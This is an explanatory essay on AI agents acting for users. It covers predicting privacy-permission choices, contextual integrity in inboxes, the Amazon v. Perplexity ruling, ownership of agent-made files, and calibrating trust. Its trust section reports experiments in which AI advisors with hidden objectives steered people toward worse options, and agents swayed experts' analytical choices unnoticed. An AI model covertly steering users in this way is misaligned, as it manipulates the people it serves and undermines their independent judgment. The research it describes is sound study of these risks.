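Older participants chose "always share" less often, and people who knew and used AI more chose it more often. Participants were also more likely to refuse when the assistant mistakenly requested extra data it didn't need, as it did in five of the 20 questions. On those five, 79% chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68% on the ordinary questions, even though they had fewer chances to refuse.

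Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict the answers. They gave a language model some facts about the person and their earlier decisions, and added predictions based on people who had decided similarly, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. The model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly. When it was limited to predictions with very high confidence, 94.4% were correct, but these covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

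The 85.1% accuracy is less impressive than it looks because participants had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so software that allowed everything would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, although it did refuse some requests. Giving it the person's decisions from one to four earlier questions raised that to 77.7%.

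The test also left out every answer that included "ask me next time", which made up more than half of all answers to requests where the data was necessary. The model was therefore predicting only cases where people had already made up their minds, and it is of little use for cases where they wanted to be asked.

The model's wrong refusals and wrong disclosures do different amounts of harm. In 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, the model would wrongly refuse about 103 and wrongly share data in about 47. If the assistant wrongly refuses to give a hotel the user's phone number, the booking stalls until the user steps in. If it wrongly sends the user's employment history to a dating app, nobody can undo the disclosure. About 93% of the model's decisions to share were right, so if a wrong disclosure does more than about 13 times the harm of a needless refusal, on average it would have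 been less harmful to refuse every request where the model chose to share.

Errors were also unevenly spread. The model refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that participants would have allowed, so an assistant built on it would often stop at checkout.

Finally, predictions in this study counted as correct when they matched the participant's choice, and participants often shared too much. They shared the name of their online workspace in 89% of the cases where the task didn't need it. A model that learns from those answers will overshare in the same way. The scenarios used no real data, and the researchers had first asked participants about privacy and warned them to be careful, so people may well share more freely in daily life. Predictions are most useful for deciding which requests to ask the user about. For data like a Social Security number, the agent should ask even when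 the model is confident.

### Other people's messages

Wu and colleagues' participants mostly made decisions about their own data. An inbox is also full of data belonging to other people, who are not shown the permission screen. Apple's October notice warned that access to communication apps can compromise the privacy of the people a user writes to.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity helps explain what could go wrong. It holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting it came from, and that a person's privacy is violated when the information moves in a way that breaks those norms, whether or not the information is secret. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer. In its later form, the theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the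 person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes.

Suppose a colleague writes, "Thursday's no good, I have a custody hearing." The assistant reads this while looking for a new time for a call, which fits the colleague's reason for writing it. It then moves the call to Friday and adds a note for everyone invited, "Moved because of a custody hearing on Thursday." Eight people now know about the hearing, which the colleague had mentioned to one person in order to reschedule.

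A scope can't prevent this, because it determines which program may read which mailbox, while the norm depends on who receives the information next and why. A count of reachable emails doesn't help much either, because the user can't tell from "41,000 emails" how many contain something a friend wrote in confidence. In Wu and colleagues' travel scenarios, "always share" was much less common across all participants for cloud storage than for calendars, so a single setting for "travel" would also be too coarse.

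One objection is that nobody has settled the norms for assistants. Some people already assume that software reads their mail, since spam filters have done so for decades, while others would be upset to learn that a language model had. A theory based on existing expectations may also favour old habits over useful new ones. Nissenbaum allows for this by accepting that a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. An assistant that warns the user about a forged invoice in the landlord's name surely meets that condition.

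As a workable default, the assistant may use a message's contents for the purpose the sender wrote it for. If a personal detail would reach someone new, the assistant leaves it out or shows the user the sentence before sending it. In the example, a reply of "Moved to Friday" would have been enough.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A user may permit an agent to shop through their account, but the account is on the store's computers. The lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity is about whether the store must also permit the agent's access.

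Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can buy things on Amazon for a customer. The two companies have argued about it in public since November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon said that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's, and that Comet hid its assistant by presenting itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the assistant acts for the customer and so may do what the customer may do.

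A lower court first sided with Amazon and issued a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from buying on Amazon during the lawsuit. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. It thought Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claim that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent, according to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges' view that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

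Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling and called Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The assistant may shop on Amazon for now. The ruling settled only the temporary order, and Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026) reports that the lawsuit continues.

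The ruling depends on who visits the website, so it may not cover every agent. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, but ChatGPT's agent mode opens pages in a remote browser, which makes it harder to argue that only the user is visiting. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held that users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told a company to stay out. The ruling also concerns hacking laws and does not give agents a right to shop. Amazon can still prohibit them in its terms, and a customer who breaks those terms might lose their account.

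Both companies have a point. If a shop could bar every outside agent, its customers would be left with the shop's own assistant, and the shop has little reason to let it point out lower prices elsewhere. But a shop that can't tell an agent from a person can't ask for extra confirmation when an agent places an odd order. That check might have stopped the journalist's $31 egg order. Agents that identified themselves would solve this problem but would be easy to block, so developers have a reason to use the user's login even where a separate identity would be safer for the user.

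### Who owns what an agent makes at work

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant for a survey. The assistant writes a project plan, opens an account with a survey company and saves notes on how each colleague likes to receive reports. The employee hasn't thought about who would own the plan, the account or the notes.

Who owns the plan usually depends on which account created the file and where. In Google Drive, a file in somebody's personal drive belongs to the account that created it, while a file in a shared drive belongs to the organisation and stays when a member leaves. If an agent uses the employee's login and saves the plan in the usual place, their personal drive, the plan belongs to the employee's account. The company can then lose it by deleting that account without transferring its files. If the agent has its own account, the plan may instead disappear when somebody closes that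 account at the end of the project. Saving to the shared drive avoids both losses, but colleagues can then read a draft that the employee hasn't checked.

An employer can decide who opens a file even if nobody owns the copyright in it. American courts have held that copyright requires a human author, so a plan that an agent produced with little human contribution may have no copyright owner.

The survey account is easier to lose, because the survey provider will send password resets to whatever address the agent entered. If the agent entered the employee's own address, the company may be locked out of its survey results after the employee leaves, and the employee may keep receiving the bills. The agent should use an address the company controls, and list every account it has opened when it reports on the task.

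Memory is the least visible of the three. Anthropic leaves it off by default for organisations, so in a company with an Enterprise account, notes about colleagues won't carry over to the next conversation unless somebody turns memory on. An employee who does the same work through a personal Pro account gets memory by default, and the notes stay in that account when the employee changes jobs. In either case, the colleagues who told the user how they like their reports, and perhaps why, have no say in whether the notes are kept.

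## Trust: matching reliance to what the agent can do

An employee who lets an assistant open accounts on the company's behalf is relying on it, whether or not they trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as letting an agent work unattended. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, which for an inbox assistant means how reliably it does the task and stays within its authorization.

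Trust is only one influence on whether people rely on an agent. Others that Lee and See name include workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own ability. A user with 300 unread emails at midnight may hand them to an assistant they don't fully trust. Someone who trusts the assistant completely may still book a car by hand because explaining the trip would take longer.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley introduced the usual terms for getting reliance wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting automation that would help. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley found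 that false alarms commonly cause disuse, so people may also stop using an assistant that keeps warning them about harmless emails.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Lee and See add that it should change as much as the agent's ability does (resolution), differ between functions (functional specificity) and keep up with changes over time (temporal specificity). Suppose an assistant files 98% of emails correctly but picks a suitable meeting time only 70% of the time. If both tasks are equally common, a user who expects 84% accuracy on each is right on average, but will check too many emails and too few meetings. The students who trusted OpenClaw less with an email to a professor than with a folder search made this kind of distinction between tasks.

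### Why approvals and ratings don't measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers need to know both whether the user relied on the agent and whether the agent was right. An approval rate measures only the user's behaviour, so Claude Code's 97% approval rate couldn't show whether people were reading the prompts. Researchers could tell by separately measuring the share of good actions users accept and the share of bad ones they reject.

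Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness. In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI advisor. Two of the three advisors had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called these two advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A company that saw 87% satisfaction would be unlikely to suspect that its product was steering customers towards bad purchases.

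The same can happen when an agent acts for somebody. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents haggled on behalf of their users, and those running on the weaker model got worse prices. Users couldn't see what an agent on the other model would have got for them. According to The Decoder, users of the weaker model rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 and users of the stronger one at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had used both, 11 preferred the run with the weaker model.

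People also fail to rely on good systems. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two thirds of the radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they often overrode it when it was confident.

### What experienced users do differently

The largest dataset on how reliance changes with experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around ten sessions.

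Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users direct their attention better, because they no longer check every harmless step.

In Anthropic's data, interruptions rise from 5% of turns among new users to 9% among experienced users. This could happen even if users become less careful, because they may also have more errors to correct. In an invented example, Claude goes wrong in 6 of a new user's 100 turns, and the user interrupts 5 of them. An experienced user gives Claude harder work, so it goes wrong in 18 of 100 turns, and the user interrupts 9 of them. The interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, but the share of errors caught falls from 83% to 50%. Anthropic accepts that harder tasks may explain part of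 the increase in its data.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The experienced group is unusual too. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approval from the start.

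Other studies suggest that knowledge of the subject matters more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people who knew the subject of their task succeeded more often and recovered from errors more easily. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so that they could break the task down and check the agent's output.

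To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, giving them tasks of similar difficulty that contain known errors. They would count refused prompts and interruptions together, because a user who turns on auto-approval no longer gets prompts to refuse. If users are learning where to direct their supervision, the share of errors they miss should stay level or fall, and their interruptions should cluster where the errors are. If they are becoming less careful, that share should rise.

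Users in the February data also had help from the agent. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. These were the most common reasons it stopped:

| Reason Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
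| To get approval before acting | 11% |

It is more reasonable to leave an agent unsupervised if it asks when it is unsure. However, Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, and models tested in HiL-Bench often guessed when they lacked a fact. A user who assumes all is well because an agent hasn't asked anything is trusting it to recognise when it is unsure.

### Trust in plausible plans

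*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured trust and correctness together. In the study, 248 people used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out. Participants were in four groups, which differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct each action or had to accept the result. For every plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

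The 63 people who could change nothing make the clearest test, because they all judged the same plans:

| Task | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | 94% | 95% |
| Book a return flight | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |

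Success ranged from 0% to 98%, but trust stayed between 79% and 94%. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had very poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability went with only small differences in trust. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant carried out only one of them. The plan for Japan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A user who approves a good plan can therefore still get a bad result, because the assistant may make mistakes when carrying it out.

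He and colleagues report a calibration score, which counts trust in a good plan and distrust of a flawed one as correct. Across the four groups, the score ranged from 75% to 97% for the three good plans and from 3% to 27% for the three flawed ones. The average was 50%, the same score someone would get by trusting all six plans. The score is a little harsh because it counts everyone who trusted the credit-card plan as wrong. Experts had found a flaw in that plan, but it still led to the right result in 78% of runs.

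Letting people take part didn't improve their calibration, although it changed some results. Correcting actions raised success on the Japan trip from 6% to 23%. Editing fixed the currency task in only about one run in ten, and it made some good plans worse. When participants could edit the alarm plan but not the actions, correct results fell from 95% to 75%. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants trusted this one more, but judged its results slightly less well (a correlation of −0.20).

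The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so its success rates don't show how well current agents perform. The findings about participants' behaviour may still apply. Today's models make fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws are probably no easier to see, and users who rarely encounter flaws have less reason to check for them.

### When both answers are defensible

All of these measures require a right answer, but many decisions people leave to agents don't have one. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what.

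The specialists used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One, described in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists didn't know about the coin flips.

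They chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. But the earlier choices also affected the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned positions on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

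When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. So asking people how much they relied on an agent isn't a reliable way to measure it.

Timing may have been part of the reason. The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no view at that point. Even those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against it. According to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect.

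The researchers had instructed the agent to take sides, and the participants, though trained in the method, were new to farming. Someone who knew farming might have resisted more. But an agent without such instructions isn't neutral either. KIberblick reports that one such agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs.

Since both options were defensible, the participants hadn't relied on bad advice. Going along with the agent may have been efficient. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, though it doesn't explain how the researchers chose who worked without AI. But the participants' judgments were no longer independent. If ten analysts use the same model and agree, a client may mistake the model's one opinion for ten separate ones.

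In the inbox assistant example, the nine o'clock call is this kind of decision. If the assistant writes "I suggest Thursday, since your colleague is usually free then", the user may agree and later remember Thursday as their own idea. The researchers suggest that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own.

### What raises trust and what would calibrate it

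Confident reports, green ticks and visible activity can all make people trust an agent more without making it more reliable, as with Magentic-UI.

A feeling of control is harder to assess. In earlier research cited by He and colleagues, people became willing to use an imperfect algorithm once they could modify its results. In their own experiment, however, taking part in the assistant's work made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted it. Yan's participants felt similarly in control under all three designs, although some designs protected them better than others.

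A designer can test such a feature by showing it to people both when the agent is right and when it is wrong. If trust rises equally in both cases, the feature makes people trust the agent more without helping them judge when it is right.

A track record for each type of task would be more informative. A product could show that the assistant has archived 300 emails, two of them wrongly, and moved 12 calls, three of which the user moved back. The record would also help users see how often mistakes happen. In studies cited by He and colleagues, people who noticed an AI system's error lost trust in it and sometimes stopped using it, which would be an overreaction to one misfiled newsletter in 300 emails.

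The record has to count actions that somebody checked, because an unnoticed mistake looks like a success. The product could ask the user to check one archived message in twenty, chosen at random. Even then, a short clean record proves little. If the errors are independent and *n* checked actions contain none, the highest error rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

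| Checked actions, all correct | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

An assistant may archive 300 newsletters in a week. A user who has it reschedule two calls a week would need almost three years to collect as much evidence about how it handles calls.

### Earning autonomy step by step

Many people would give an agent more freedom gradually, as they would a new secretary. The agent first suggests actions, then acts with approval, then acts alone, so the user can learn its weaknesses while it can do little harm. Claude Code's users did roughly this when the product asked first by default. New users now start in auto mode, so they skip the early stages unless they choose otherwise.

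An agent's track record is evidence about a particular combination of model, harness, tools and task, and any of these can change without the user doing anything. The comparison with a secretary misses this because it assumes the user is always relying on the same person. Summer Yue went through the stages in the right order, but her agent's good record on a toy inbox didn't carry over to her real one.

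Some evidence suggests that users don't reset their trust when the model changes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But growth would also be smooth if people carried their trust over from one model to the next without checking the new one. The figure covers only extreme cases from a changing population of users, so it can't establish either explanation.

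Even a better model may interpret "clear my inbox" differently from the one the user got to know. New models are usually better, so relying on an old record probably errs on the side of caution, but only on average.

Returning to the first stage after every update would be safer in theory, but it would bring back the prompts that people stop reading. To reduce how much each user has to check, the developer could instead pool checked results from many users of the new version. With enough users, collecting results for 300 moved calls might take an hour rather than three years. The pooled results would show how often the new model picks the wrong time, but not whether this user's colleague minds Thursdays. The user's own record is still useful for that, because the colleague hasn't changed.

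Stages should also depend on the consequences of an error, as well as on how long the agent has behaved well. Archiving needs hardly any probation, since the user can reverse it. Permanent deletion remains risky even after 300 runs without an error, because that record is still consistent with an error rate of 1%. At that rate, an assistant allowed to delete 4,000 old emails could destroy 40 that the user wanted to keep.
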